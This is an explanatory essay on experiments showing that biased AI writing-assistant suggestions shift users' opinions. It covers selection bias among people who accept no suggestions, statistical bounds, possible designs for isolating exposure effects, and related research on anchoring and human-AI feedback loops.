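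Researchers have a good reason to report an average that includes every participant. In older experiments that asked people to write against their own opinions, psychologists usually dropped anyone who failed to follow the instructions. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) object that people with the strongest attitudes are more likely to defy the instructions and less likely to change their minds, so dropping them makes an effect easier to find. They kept everyone in their main analysis, an approach called intention-to-treat analysis.

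Similarly, leaving out people who accepted no suggestions would probably have made the writing assistant look more persuasive than it was. If Williams-Ceci meant that the shift remains when these people are included, she was describing a strength of the study. But that finding covers everyone who was given an assistant, however they used it, so it doesn't isolate what happened to the people who ignored the suggestions.

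Williams-Ceci adds that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough even if people resist using them". This does not follow from an average over all participants. It would follow more naturally from a separate result for those who accepted no suggestions, and people sometimes say "including" when they mean that something was true of each part of a group. Her wording, "may be enough", is more cautious than most of the press coverage.

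Science News reports that participants with an assistant, "including those who did not accept any of the AI's suggestions", moved almost half a point. This could mean either that those who accepted nothing also shifted, or only that they were counted in the average. The subheading is less ambiguous, saying that suggestions can nudge people's views "even when users ignore them". The same reporter, Sujata Gupta, rewrote the story for younger readers as *Sneaky* in Science News Explores, which says the half-point shift "was true even for people who saw but didn't use" the suggestions. Scientific American also reports a shift towards the assistant's position among participants, "including people who didn't use the AI's suggested text at all".

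The version for younger readers makes the strongest claim, that people who accepted no suggestions shifted by the same half point as everyone else. If that were right, accepting suggestions would have added little or nothing to the effect of seeing them. That is hard to reconcile with Williams-Ceci's own view that the shift had something to do with people writing in a more biased way.

None of these articles gives a separate figure for non-acceptors. The abstracts of the published paper and two earlier versions do not mention them either, which suggests that the researchers did not regard this as one of their main results. Dolan's "even among" may well rest on a separate analysis in the paper, but the value of that analysis would depend on what the non-acceptors were compared with. In the testing experiment, the obvious comparison is with the whole control group, although the non-acceptors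 had selected themselves and may have held different opinions from the start. The four-issue experiment would allow a better comparison, between each non-acceptor's answer and the one that person had given weeks before. But the 30% figure appears in Dolan's account of the testing experiment.

### What the static list adds

The researchers decided which participants would read the AI's case for testing as a list of arguments, with no suggestions to accept, whereas the non-acceptors chose not to accept the suggestions they saw. Comparing the list readers with the control group is therefore a fairer test of how reading such arguments affects opinions.

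The attitudes of people who read a list of the arguments "did not shift as much" as those of people with the assistant, according to Neuroscience News. If suggestions have a stronger effect than reading the arguments, exposure alone cannot explain the whole shift. The other cause is most likely writing, because people with the assistant could put its arguments into their own essays with a keystroke.

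Without the size of the shift in the static-text group, it is unclear how much of the half-point shift came from exposure. "Not as much" could mean a shift almost as large as the one with the assistant or one close to zero.

A list also differs from inline suggestions in ways unrelated to acceptance. Participants read the list once, before they started writing, and could skim it. Inline suggestions kept appearing at the cursor while participants were deciding what to say, and Bhat and colleagues found that people had trouble ignoring them. The assistant also continued each person's own sentences, whereas the researchers had generated the list before the experiment. Someone who begins "Tests are unfair, but" may find an argument that completes her sentence more persuasive than the same argument on a list. So inline suggestions might influence people who never accept them more than a list would,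 and the comparison cannot rule this out.

The researchers changed their account of this result as they revised the paper. In an early version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, they concluded only that the information in the suggestions did not fully explain the assistant's influence. In a later preprint, they attributed the influence partly to people incorporating "biased viewpoints into their own writing". In the published abstract, they again concluded only that one explanation was incomplete, this time that the suggestions make biased information easier to bring to mind. They also stopped describing the static text as the assistant's own suggestions and called it "similar suggestions" instead.

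The more cautious wording fits the evidence better because the comparison shows that something besides the listed arguments mattered, but not what it was. The experiment could have included another group that saw suggestions at the cursor in an editor with the tab key disabled. If that group had shifted as much as the people with a working assistant, being able to accept suggestions would have made no difference. If it had shifted only as much as the people who read the list, the gap would be due to accepting suggestions or to something that follows from it.

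### Dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had not designed the experiments to identify a psychological mechanism. She named three possible mechanisms, all from earlier research on people who write or argue for positions they do not hold.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. For example, a woman who supports the death penalty might accept an AI-suggested sentence calling it unconstitutional because she is in a hurry. She would then know that she supports the penalty but has just argued against it. She couldn't undo having written the sentence, but she could reduce the discomfort by deciding she has doubts about the penalty after all.

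The theory predicts that this will happen more when people feel free to refuse, because they cannot blame anyone else for what they wrote. If so, accepting a suggestion would persuade people more when they were free to decline it. Vaidis and colleagues tested the prediction with 4,898 recruits in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They asked one group of students to write in favour of raising tuition fees at their university and reminded them that taking part was voluntary. A second group got the same task without the reminder, and a third wrote on a neutral subject.

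Students who had the reminder and argued for higher fees ended up more favourable to them than students who wrote the neutral essay (d = 0.26). Their opinions had also changed more since a survey taken before the session (d = 0.31). But they were no more favourable than students who had been told to write the essay (d = −0.03), even though the reminder did make people feel freer to refuse. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Willem Sleegers says that the effect of the essay tends to support the core hypothesis of cognitive dissonance theory, while David Vaidis stresses that choice had no effect. Arguing for a position does tend to shift people towards it, whether or not dissonance is the reason, and this is the finding that is useful for understanding writing assistants.

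Cognitive dissonance is unlikely to move users toward the assistant's position if they accept none of its suggestions. They wrote every sentence of their essays themselves, so they have no borrowed claims to reconcile with their opinions. If anything, they might justify rejecting the suggestions by judging them poor, which would move their opinions away from the assistant's.

Self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, leads to much the same conclusion. Someone who has declined four sentences in favour of testing has more reason to infer that she opposes it than that she favours it. Either theory could explain a shift towards the assistant's position in someone who accepted no suggestions but put their ideas in her own words, because she would then have written those ideas herself.

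Biased scanning is the most promising of the three explanations for writers who accepted no suggestions, but the term has more than one meaning. Williams-Ceci uses it for the possibility that the assistant's viewpoints become more accessible in working memory, which could happen even if the writer accepts no suggestions. A writer who has just read about the Eighth Amendment may think of it again during the survey and less easily recall her own reasons for supporting the death penalty. Bhat and colleagues cite priming research to support a similar idea, that even brief exposure to a concept can make it easier to recall and affect how people interpret what they read next.

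The older definition of biased scanning is narrower. In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) says it happens when a person agrees to argue for a position and is then temporarily motivated to look for arguments that support it. A person who accepts none of the AI's suggestions has not agreed to argue for its position, and is usually looking for arguments for her own side.

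Greenwald's own experiments show that opinions can change without any writing. He told 50 students that they would have to write an essay favouring either general or specialised college education, and he assigned each student a side. They first judged whether ten statements, half on each side, were valid, and then rated their opinions from 0 to 20, with higher scores favouring specialised education. They never wrote the essays. Among students who initially preferred general education, those expecting to argue for specialised education averaged 10.15, and those expecting to defend their own view averaged 6.87. Among students who initially preferred specialised education, the gap was smaller, 14.08 against 13.10.

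Every student had judged the same ten statements, so exposure alone does not explain the difference in their opinions. The difference came from the side they expected to take. Students preparing to argue against their own view accepted about as many statements for one side as for the other. Those preparing to defend it mostly accepted the statements that supported it and rejected the rest. A woman writing to defend the death penalty is like the students defending their own view, so she will probably find fault with the suggested sentence about the Eighth Amendment. A writer who is undecided, or who reads each suggestion to see whether she could use it, may consider it more fairly and be more open to persuasion, even if she declines it.

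Later evidence for biased scanning was mixed. *The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy* reports two experiments in which people had to argue against their own view. In one, they had time to listen to only half the available material, and they chose mainly arguments for the side they had to defend. In the other, they had time for everything, and they turned first to arguments for their own view. Contrary to the hypothesis, paying them more affected neither what they listened to nor how much their attitudes changed.

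The suggestions may simply contain new arguments that readers find convincing, a possibility that Jakesch and colleagues considered in 2023 but that Williams-Ceci's explanations leave out. Ordinary persuasion could affect people who accepted no suggestions, as could the broad version of biased scanning. But both should also affect people who read a list of arguments, and the list had a weaker effect than the assistant. Unless suggestions at the cursor are much more persuasive than the same arguments in a list, we should expect people who accepted none to have shifted by less than the average of nearly half a point.

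### How long the shift lasts

The researchers measured only the short-term effect. They surveyed participants in the four-issue experiment weeks before the writing task, but did not check weeks after it whether the shift in their opinions had lasted. The experiments also do not show whether the effect would accumulate in someone who used a biased assistant every day.

Naaman told Science News that to change the result of an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania." The shift in their opinions would have to last until polling day and be strong enough to change how they vote. Greenwald cites two studies from the 1960s in which opinions that people had themselves argued for persisted better than opinions they had taken in passively. If the same is true of writing assistants, the shift would fade sooner in people who only read the suggestions than in people who put the assistant's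 arguments into their essays.

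## Why people who accept nothing are hard to compare with a control group

In an experiment on a writing assistant, access to the assistant is randomly assigned, but participants choose whether to accept its suggestions. They choose after seeing the suggestions, often for reasons that also affect their survey answers. For example, a woman who strongly supports the death penalty is more likely than most people to decline every sentence against it, and more likely to say afterwards that she supports it. The control group includes both people who would have accepted suggestions and people who would have accepted none, but the data don't show which are which because none of them were offered any. Some of the difference between non-acceptors and the whole control group is therefore selection bias.

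This mistake is common. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (2018), Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres found that researchers had selected participants, or adjusted the results, by something the treatment could have changed in 35 of 75 experiments in three leading political science journals. To show how this can distort results, they told a random group of participants that Donald Trump had named Allison Eid, a judge in Colorado, as a possible Supreme Court nominee, then asked all participants how likely they would be to vote to keep her in her post. The endorsement lowered her support by an average of 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But it appeared to raise her support by 0.26 points among people who considered themselves ideologically close to her, and to lower it by 0.46 points among everyone else.

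Both subgroup figures are biased. The endorsement made Eid look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after hearing about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without hearing about it. Splitting the sample by closeness therefore compared conservatives with centrists. The mismatch can be worse in a writing experiment, because researchers can identify the people in the treatment group who declined every suggestion, but not the people in the control group who would have done the same.

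### What the average leaves open

Suppose that an assistant shifts opinions by 0.5 points on average and that 30% of the people who have it accept nothing, roughly as in the 2026 experiment on standardised testing. If non-acceptors shifted by x and everyone else by y, then

0.3x + 0.7y = 0.5.

As with the 2023 averages, many pairs of x and y fit. If x is 0.5, y is also 0.5, which means accepting suggestions made no difference. If x is zero, y is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, which means seeing suggestions without accepting any had no effect.

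Montgomery and colleagues recommend a standard method for experiments in which some people don't take the treatment. It uses random assignment as an "instrument", which in a simple case like this means dividing the average effect by the share of people who took the treatment. Here that gives an effect of 0.71 for the people who accepted at least one suggestion. But the method assumes that being assigned the treatment has no effect on people who don't take it. That is reasonable for a pill left in its bottle. A declined suggestion, however, has already appeared on the writer's screen. Reporting 0.71 therefore assumes that seeing suggestions had no effect on people who accepted none, which is the question in dispute.

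### How sorting can reverse a result

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people write with an assistant that argues for the high end of a five-point scale. Half start at 4 and half at 2. People who already agree with the assistant seldom reject all its suggestions, while people who disagree often reject them all. Seeing the suggestions moves people up by an average of 0.3 points, whether or not they accept any.

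| Starting opinion | People | Accept nothing | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 50 (10%) | 4.3 |
| 2 | 500 | 250 (50%) | 2.3 |

The 300 non-acceptors start at an average of

(50 × 4 + 250 × 2) / 300 = 2.33

and finish at 2.63. A control group with the same mix of opinions averages 3.0. Subtracting one from the other gives 2.63 − 3.0 = −0.37, so the assistant seems to have driven the non-acceptors away from its position when it actually drew them towards it. The 700 people who accepted something finish at 3.59 and seem to have shifted by 0.59, about twice the true amount. Anyone reading these two figures would probably conclude that the assistant persuades people who use it and annoys people who don't. In fact it had the same effect on both.

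Sorting can also work the other way. Suppose that half the people who start at 4 accept nothing, but only a tenth of those who start at 2 do. The non-acceptors then start at an average of 3.67. If the suggestions have no effect, these people also finish at 3.67, and comparing them with the control group gives an apparent shift of 0.67 towards the assistant's position.

This second pattern is less obvious but quite possible. In the testing experiment, people who write easily may have declined suggestions because they already had a sentence in mind. If such people also did well in exams and think well of them, those who accepted nothing would have favoured standardised tests from the start. People decline suggestions for many reasons besides disagreement. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed found the assistant's view of social media unoriginal, and a trained writer disliked being offered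 examples before finishing an overview. People could have either preference whatever they thought of social media.

In the 2023 logs, people who disagreed with the assistant seem to have accepted fewer suggestions, as in the table. If the same was true for standardised testing, comparing non-acceptors with the whole control group would understate the exposure effect, and any shift that still appeared would be more convincing. But the 2023 pattern is based on opinions that people recalled after writing, and on a different subject.

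### What an earlier survey repairs

Asking participants for their opinions before the writing task would solve the problem in the table. Researchers could then compare the 50 non-acceptors who started at 4, and the 250 who started at 2, with control participants who started at the same score. Both comparisons give a difference of 0.3. Subtracting each person's earlier answer from the later one gives the same result, since the non-acceptors rose from 2.33 to 2.63 while the control group stayed at 3.0.

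In practice, people don't give the same answer every time. Suppose half the participants usually hold an opinion of 4 and half an opinion of 2, but any single answer is equally likely to be one point above or below the person's usual opinion. The people who answer 3 in the early survey are then an even mix of the two kinds, so control participants who answered 3 will average 3 when they answer again. Among non-acceptors who answered 3, however, people whose usual opinion is 2 outnumber the others five to one, because they are five times as likely to accept nothing. This group will average 2.33 the next time, so the comparison shows a shift of −0.67 even if the assistant had no effect.

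The cause is regression to the mean, in which people who give an unusual answer tend to return towards their usual one. Matching people on a single answer can pair those whose usual answers differ, and their later answers then move apart. Subtracting one survey's average from the other's avoids the problem here, since the non-acceptors as a whole average 2.33 in both.

But subtraction fails if an event between the surveys affects both the writer's opinion and her willingness to accept suggestions. Say a woman reads about a brutal murder on the morning of the session. She supports the death penalty more than she did weeks ago, turns down every suggestion against it and gives a firmer answer in the survey. Her answers shift away from the assistant's position, but the news story caused the shift. The control group has read the same news, but people who reacted as she did make up a larger share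 of the non-acceptors than of the control group.

An opinion survey also doesn't measure how confident people are. Two participants may both answer 2 when one has argued about the death penalty for twenty years and the other has barely thought about it. The more confident one is probably more likely to decline every suggestion and less likely to change her answer for any reason, including having written a post about it. If writing in defence of the death penalty makes control participants slightly more favourable to it, while confident non-acceptors don't change their views, the comparison will show a difference that the assistant did not cause. Researchers could also ask about confidence, writing skill and attitudes to AI, but they can't adjust for differences they didn't think to measure.

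A well-known medical example of people sorting themselves in this way is the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs in men who had already had a heart attack. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, about a third of the men in its placebo group took less than 80% of their pills. After five years, the survival rate was 10.9 percentage points higher among the men who had taken at least 80%. The pills contained no drug, so most or all of the gap must have come from differences between the men, such as how ill they were or how well they looked after themselves. The original analysts adjusted for many such differences in 1980 but could not remove the gap.

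In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, Murray and Hernán (2018) largely closed the gap by adjusting for 39 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, most of which clinicians recorded again every four months. Their earlier re-analysis had reduced the gap to 2.5 points. The new estimates ran from −0.7 to 4.5, with margins of error of about ten points either way. They conclude that adjustment can work when researchers have rich data from before and after assignment. A writing experiment that lasts a few minutes and has one earlier survey provides much less data for adjustment.

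Asking people's opinions in advance can also change how they respond to the assistant, which is why Jakesch and colleagues did not do so in 2023. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this dilemma in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*. A question asked before the treatment may prime people to react differently to it, while answers given afterwards may be affected by the treatment. They cite evidence that some priming lasts for weeks, but also a set of experiments in which it made little difference whether researchers asked just before the treatment or in an earlier survey. A gap of weeks, as in the 2026 experiment on four issues, therefore seems a sensible compromise. Researchers could check it by giving the early survey to a random half of the participants and comparing the assistant's average effect in the two halves.

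### People who would have accepted nothing

People who accepted nothing should be compared with control participants who would also have accepted nothing if they had been given an assistant. The statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin named groups of this kind principal strata. Each stratum is defined by how people would respond under every possible assignment, including the one they did not get. In a medical trial, for instance, one stratum consists of patients who would survive with or without the treatment, and another consists of patients who would survive only with it.

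Some people in a writing experiment would accept at least one suggestion if they had an assistant, and others would accept none. These are the only two principal strata, because nobody can accept a suggestion without an assistant. *Hard, harder, hardest* points out that principal strata in general work like traits people had before the experiment, since the group a person is assigned to doesn't change her stratum. Random assignment should therefore spread both kinds of people evenly between the groups. If 30% of the people with an assistant accept nothing, about 30% of the control group would have done the same, but nobody knows which members of the control group those are.

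That share is enough to set bounds on the exposure effect, the lowest and highest values that fit the data. In the invented example, the 300 non-acceptors finished at 2.63. If the control group also has 1,000 members, about 300 of them would have accepted nothing. At one extreme, all 300 are people who answer 2, and the exposure effect is 2.63 − 2 = 0.63. At the other, all 300 answer 4, and the effect is 2.63 − 4 = −1.37. Both the true value of 0.3 and zero lie between these bounds.

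The bounds for the 2023 experiment would be too wide to help. About a quarter of the people with an assistant accepted nothing, while 33% of the control group said that social media is not good for society and 35% said that it is. The control participants who would have accepted nothing could therefore all have said no, or all have said yes. If no counts as −1 and yes as 1, the bounds on the exposure effect are two points apart, the full length of the scale, while the average shift the researchers were trying to explain was 0.18.

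Assumptions can narrow such a range. Blackwell and colleagues narrow theirs, in a problem where the data alone also rule out almost nothing, by assuming that certain influences work in only one direction. A similar assumption here would be that people who accept nothing are, on average, no more favourable to the assistant's side than the whole control group. In the invented example, the control participants who would have accepted nothing would then average at most 3.0, and the bounds would narrow to between −0.37 and 0.63. The lower bound equals the misleading figure from the simple comparison, so a positive result from that comparison would be good evidence of an exposure effect if the assumption held. An early survey would help to check the assumption. It would also narrow the bounds further, because researchers could calculate them separately for people with the same starting opinion.

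Some statisticians doubt the value of estimates for a group whose members nobody can identify. In a panel discussion at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen raised this objection to studying people who would catch HIV with or without a vaccine. Devan Mehrotra, who had used such a group in the main analysis of a vaccine trial, defended the approach. Tchetgen Tchetgen was less troubled by groups based on who takes a treatment, in trials where the control group has no access to it. Writing experiments meet that condition. But he was also assuming double blinding, where neither patients nor doctors know who has the real drug, and writers can see whether they are getting suggestions.

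The effect on people who would accept nothing is still worth estimating, because the opt-out framing is meant to reassure them. But it should not be used as an estimate of how exposure affects everyone else. If a suggestion persuades a writer and she then accepts the next one, she no longer counts as a non-acceptor, so the people left in the group are disproportionately those on whom reading had little effect. Who belongs to the group also depends on the assistant and the task. Someone who turns down four long suggestions from GPT-3.5 might accept the fifth, or a shorter one from a better model.

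### Experiments that would isolate exposure

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning who can accept suggestions. If one group writes with the tab key disabled, everyone in it sees suggestions but accepts none, so researchers can compare the whole group with a randomly assigned control group. The static-text condition in 2026 had this advantage but did not show its arguments at the cursor. Each group would need about 400 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, or about 1,600 for d = 0.1.

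However, locking the accept key changes the experience. People who can't use a suggestion may stop reading after the first few, or may read with less suspicion because they have nothing to decide. They can still retype an idea in their own words, so researchers would have to compare the posts with the suggestions. Locking the key also prevents people from declining suggestions, which may itself strengthen a writer's opinion. Researchers could instead leave the key working and pay people a small bonus for typing every word themselves. Most would then decline, but they could attribute that to the bonus, which is not why people decline suggestions in everyday writing.

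To separate the effect of the argument from that of the interruption, a placebo group writing about the death penalty could see neutral grey sentences on the same subject, such as how many states have the death penalty. Even a neutral fact may favour one side, though. Sentences about something else, such as gardening, would not be as distracting as the arguments for long, because people would soon learn to ignore them.

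Comparing the non-acceptors in the placebo group with those in the opinionated group would bring selection bias back in. Almost everyone would decline the gardening sentences, but only certain kinds of people would decline all the opinionated ones. Even if equal numbers declined in both groups, that would not prove they were the same kinds of people. Montgomery and colleagues make this point about people who fail attention checks. The placebo works only when researchers compare whole groups, ideally with the accept key disabled in both.

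Researchers could also have the software randomly choose which argument to suggest at each pause in a session. One writer might see an argument about wrongful convictions, and another might see one about the cost of appeals. Afterwards, everyone would rate how convincing they found each argument, including those they had not seen. Comparing each writer's ratings of the arguments she saw with her ratings of those she didn't would remove the influence of stable traits such as stubbornness or a general dislike of AI. Her overall opinion would be harder to study this way, because she has only one, and reading about wrongful convictions might also make her think about appeals. This design also doesn't fully solve the problem of non-acceptors, since the arguments a writer sees affect whether she accepts any.

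*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes another way to use people as their own comparison. Participants first judged on their own whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. In later trials they gave their answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change theirs. The researchers therefore knew what each person thought before seeing the AI's answer. An inline assistant provides no such record, because it often suggests a sentence before the writer has thought of one. Researchers could ask writers to state their view at every pause, but stating it would also make the writers more committed to it.

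Eye tracking would show which suggestions people looked at, separating non-acceptors who read the grey text from those who never did, but it can't show whether they understood an argument or thought about it. People also choose what to read, so comparing readers with non-readers raises the same self-sorting problem as comparing acceptors with non-acceptors. Eye tracking is safest as a check on the experiments above. If people with a locked key show no shift, it matters a great deal whether they read the suggestions and were unmoved or looked elsewhere.

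These designs show how long an effect lasts only if researchers repeat the survey weeks later. A second survey would help to separate a real change of mind from an argument that was still fresh in memory, and would make people less likely to give the answer they think the researchers want. But some participants will not come back. If people whom the assistant annoyed are more likely to drop out, those who return are another self-selected group. Montgomery and colleagues suggest calculating how much extreme answers from the missing people could change the result, or making a special effort to reach a random sample of them. If a delayed survey found no shift, the suggestions might never have changed anyone's mind, or the change might have worn off.

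## Anchoring, from arbitrary numbers to AI judgments that people overrule

For fifty years, psychologists have studied how people are influenced by values they have just rejected. This research is on anchoring, the pull of a previously seen value or judgment on a person's own later judgment. Researchers randomly choose which number each participant sees and usually ask whether it is too high or too low, so everyone has to reject it. Because participants don't choose whether to reject the number, these experiments avoid the selection bias that makes it hard to study people who don't accept AI suggestions.

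Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe the best-known example. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Participants then gave their own estimates. The median was 25% in a group whose number was 10, and 45% in a group whose number was 65. The two starting numbers were 55 points apart and the estimates 20 points apart, so the estimates differed by

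(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36,

or about a third of the distance between the anchors. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A participant who answered "lower" had dismissed 65 as too high, and knew that it came from a wheel, but it still influenced the estimate.

### Why a rejected number might still have an effect

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move towards a more believable value and stop too soon. Someone who finds anything from 20% to 45% plausible might come down from 65 and stop at 45, or go up from 10 and stop at 20. The starting point can also be the person's own unfinished calculation. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Others saw the same numbers in ascending order, which gives smaller products in the first few steps,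 and their median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

If anchoring occurs because people adjust away from the anchor but stop too soon, those with less time should stop closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was either double the true length or about half of it, with a hint that the truth lay below or above. Although they knew the figures were wrong, their estimates averaged 1,567 kilometres longer after the high figures than after the low ones, for rivers of about the same length. A time limit halved the time people took but did not significantly strengthen the effect. This was a weak test because people with the limit did not report feeling more hurried, but time made no difference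 in the other three studies either. The researchers would discard this version of the theory, though they still think some form of adjustment is the most promising explanation.

Another explanation, the selective accessibility model, attributes anchoring to recall. To decide whether the figure could be 65%, a person looks for reasons why it might be, perhaps by thinking of all the African countries she can name. Those facts then come to mind more easily when she makes her own estimate. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, tested the model's prediction that an anchor should add nothing if the final question would bring the same facts to mind anyway. The effect did weaken in such cases. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a failed 2019 replication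 of a key result behind the model. Röseler and colleagues consider the model falsified.

Under the third main explanation, scale distortion, an anchor changes how people use the scale but not what they think about the object. After a person considers 800 metres, 300 metres seems short to her, so she needs a bigger number to describe the Eiffel Tower even though she pictures it as she did before. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, reasoned that any such distortion should disappear once people think about other lengths. He had 512 people in Prague spin a simulated slot machine to get a number for each of 13 objects and say whether the object was larger or smaller than that number of metres. They estimated the sizes only after making all 13 comparisons, so twelve other questions about metres came between each anchor and its estimate. An anchor of 1,000 instead of 1 still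 raised the estimate for that object by about 234 metres, while the number a person had considered immediately before had little effect.

Bahník says his results fit easily with selective accessibility, but might also fit with adjustment if people remembered the anchors. He cites earlier experiments in which anchors influenced people's estimates a week later and how much they would pay for goods eight weeks later. A rejected value can therefore still influence people after the session, at least when it is a number.

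### Passing numbers and explicit warnings

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 on a measure read in the same way as d. This is large by the usual rule of thumb, and it stays large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But almost half the results compare a high anchor with a low one, which can give a bigger difference than comparing either with no anchor. The meta-analysis also reports weaker or absent effects when the anchor is random, measures something different from the question, or is incidental, meaning that people saw the number but were not asked to compare it with anything.

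*A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) provided the original evidence for incidental anchors. The researchers gave students an identification number of about 1,930 and later asked how many doctors the local phone book listed. Compared with students who had no number, those who had only checked the colour of its ink gave slightly higher estimates, and those who had compared it with the number of doctors gave much higher ones. In another experiment, copying out 35 numbers for a supposed handwriting study raised students' estimates of how many fellow students would get cancer, but copying seven did not.

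These results for numbers seen in passing now look doubtful. Replication Index, a website on the credibility of psychological research, reports that a replication of incidental anchoring found an effect size of d = 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. If merely noticing a number has so little effect, there is little reason to expect anchoring from grey text that a writer has only glanced at.

Wilson and colleagues' experiment on warnings provides stronger evidence, because it had people compare an identification number with the number of local doctors. All 408 participants said they knew little about how many doctors there were. Those who saw no identification number estimated 219 on average. The researchers warned some of the others that having a large number in mind can raise later answers, and asked them not to let this happen. Groups who heard the warning before making the comparison still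 averaged between 487 and 539. Another group heard the warning only after giving estimates that averaged 745. They then lowered their answers, but every group given a number, warned or not, still ended up significantly above the group without one.

The warnings did have some effect. One group was told, wrongly, that large numbers lower people's answers, and it averaged 641, more than the groups given the correct warning. People seem to have adjusted their answers in the direction the warning implied without knowing how much to adjust. Most thought the number had influenced other people more than themselves. Those who reported no influence at all averaged 365, well above the 219 of the group given no number.

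Röseler and colleagues (2024) likewise found no evidence that warnings changed anchoring in three replications with 657 people. But *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, and *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* both found that debiasing measures reduced it. Such measures can go beyond warnings, for example by asking people to think of reasons why the anchor is wrong. The 2026 warnings about biased writing assistants also failed, though not necessarily because of anchoring.

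Anchors can also come from someone with an obvious interest in the outcome. *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, describes a study in which the length of the sentence a prosecutor demanded influenced trial judges who averaged more than 15 years' experience. Judges can reject the demand, much as writers can reject a suggestion, but the cases differ because a judge must decide on a number of months and the demand is in the same unit.

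### Overruling an AI about faces

The experiments on faces in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* measured people's own judgments while they were overruling an AI. Participants saw each set of twelve faces for half a second, then judged whether it was more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half the sets were sadder. The researchers had trained the AI on the answers of 50 earlier participants, who had chosen "more sad" 53% of the time. The AI exaggerated this slight bias, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time.

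Fifty new participants first judged 150 sets of faces alone and called 49.9% of them more sad. For each of the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. They switched in 32.7% of disagreements and overruled the AI in the rest. Even so, the share of sets they called more sad in their first answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 with the AI to 61.4% in the last, about three quarters of the way from their original rate to the AI's. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces, so they could not have been copying it.

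In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, a number affects the estimate made straight after it. Here, participants instead picked up a tendency from earlier answers and applied it to new faces, which is a different process. The researchers describe this as learning and note that it can be perfectly rational if people believe the AI is better at the task. They had told participants that the algorithm "was trained to perform the task".

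To find out whether the AI's answers or its reputation mattered more, the researchers recruited other groups of 50. Some saw the AI's answers but believed they came from a person. Others saw answers from people, either correctly labelled or presented as an AI's. The people supplying those answers were less biased than the AI, calling about 55% of sets more sad.

| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when it disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
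|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

The rise in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance, so seeing other people's answers did not by itself make participants more biased. Participants' beliefs about the source influenced how often they switched much more than the real source did. The real source had more influence on the drift in their own first answers, although their beliefs also made a difference as the trials went on. Whether an answer affects people's later judgments may therefore depend only partly on whether they accept it.

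People who believed that the AI was a person overruled it in five disagreements out of six, and their first answers still drifted by 3.9 points. It is tempting to conclude that someone who never switched would have drifted as well, but the figures do not establish this. Suppose the drift came entirely from switching and was proportional to it. Participants who switched 16.8% of the time would then drift by

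6.4 × 16.8 / 32.7 = 3.3 points.

The observed 3.9 has a margin of error of about two points, so it is consistent with both this assumption and an effect of merely seeing the answers. Switching may have taught people to see sadness, and these averages include people who switched often.

### Influence without anything to accept

In another experiment in the same article, participants could not choose whether to accept a particular answer. The researchers asked 120 people what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. After each estimate, participants decided how much weight to give an algorithm's answer in a joint response, but saw that answer only after deciding. One algorithm overstated the percentage by about 25 points on average. While working with it, participants' own estimates were too high by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 at the start. In a follow-up, 50 people worked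 only with the biased algorithm, and the bias in their own estimates reached an average of 5 points and grew from block to block.

Participants also worked with an algorithm whose errors were just as large but went in both directions, and it did not consistently bias their estimates. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured the two influences as equally strong.

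Participants could still choose to trust the biased algorithm by giving it weight in the joint response. A third experiment gave them nothing to accept or trust. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. A hundred participants did 100 rounds of a task in which they picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six portraits of men and women of different races. They then looked at the AI's pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. Among people who looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

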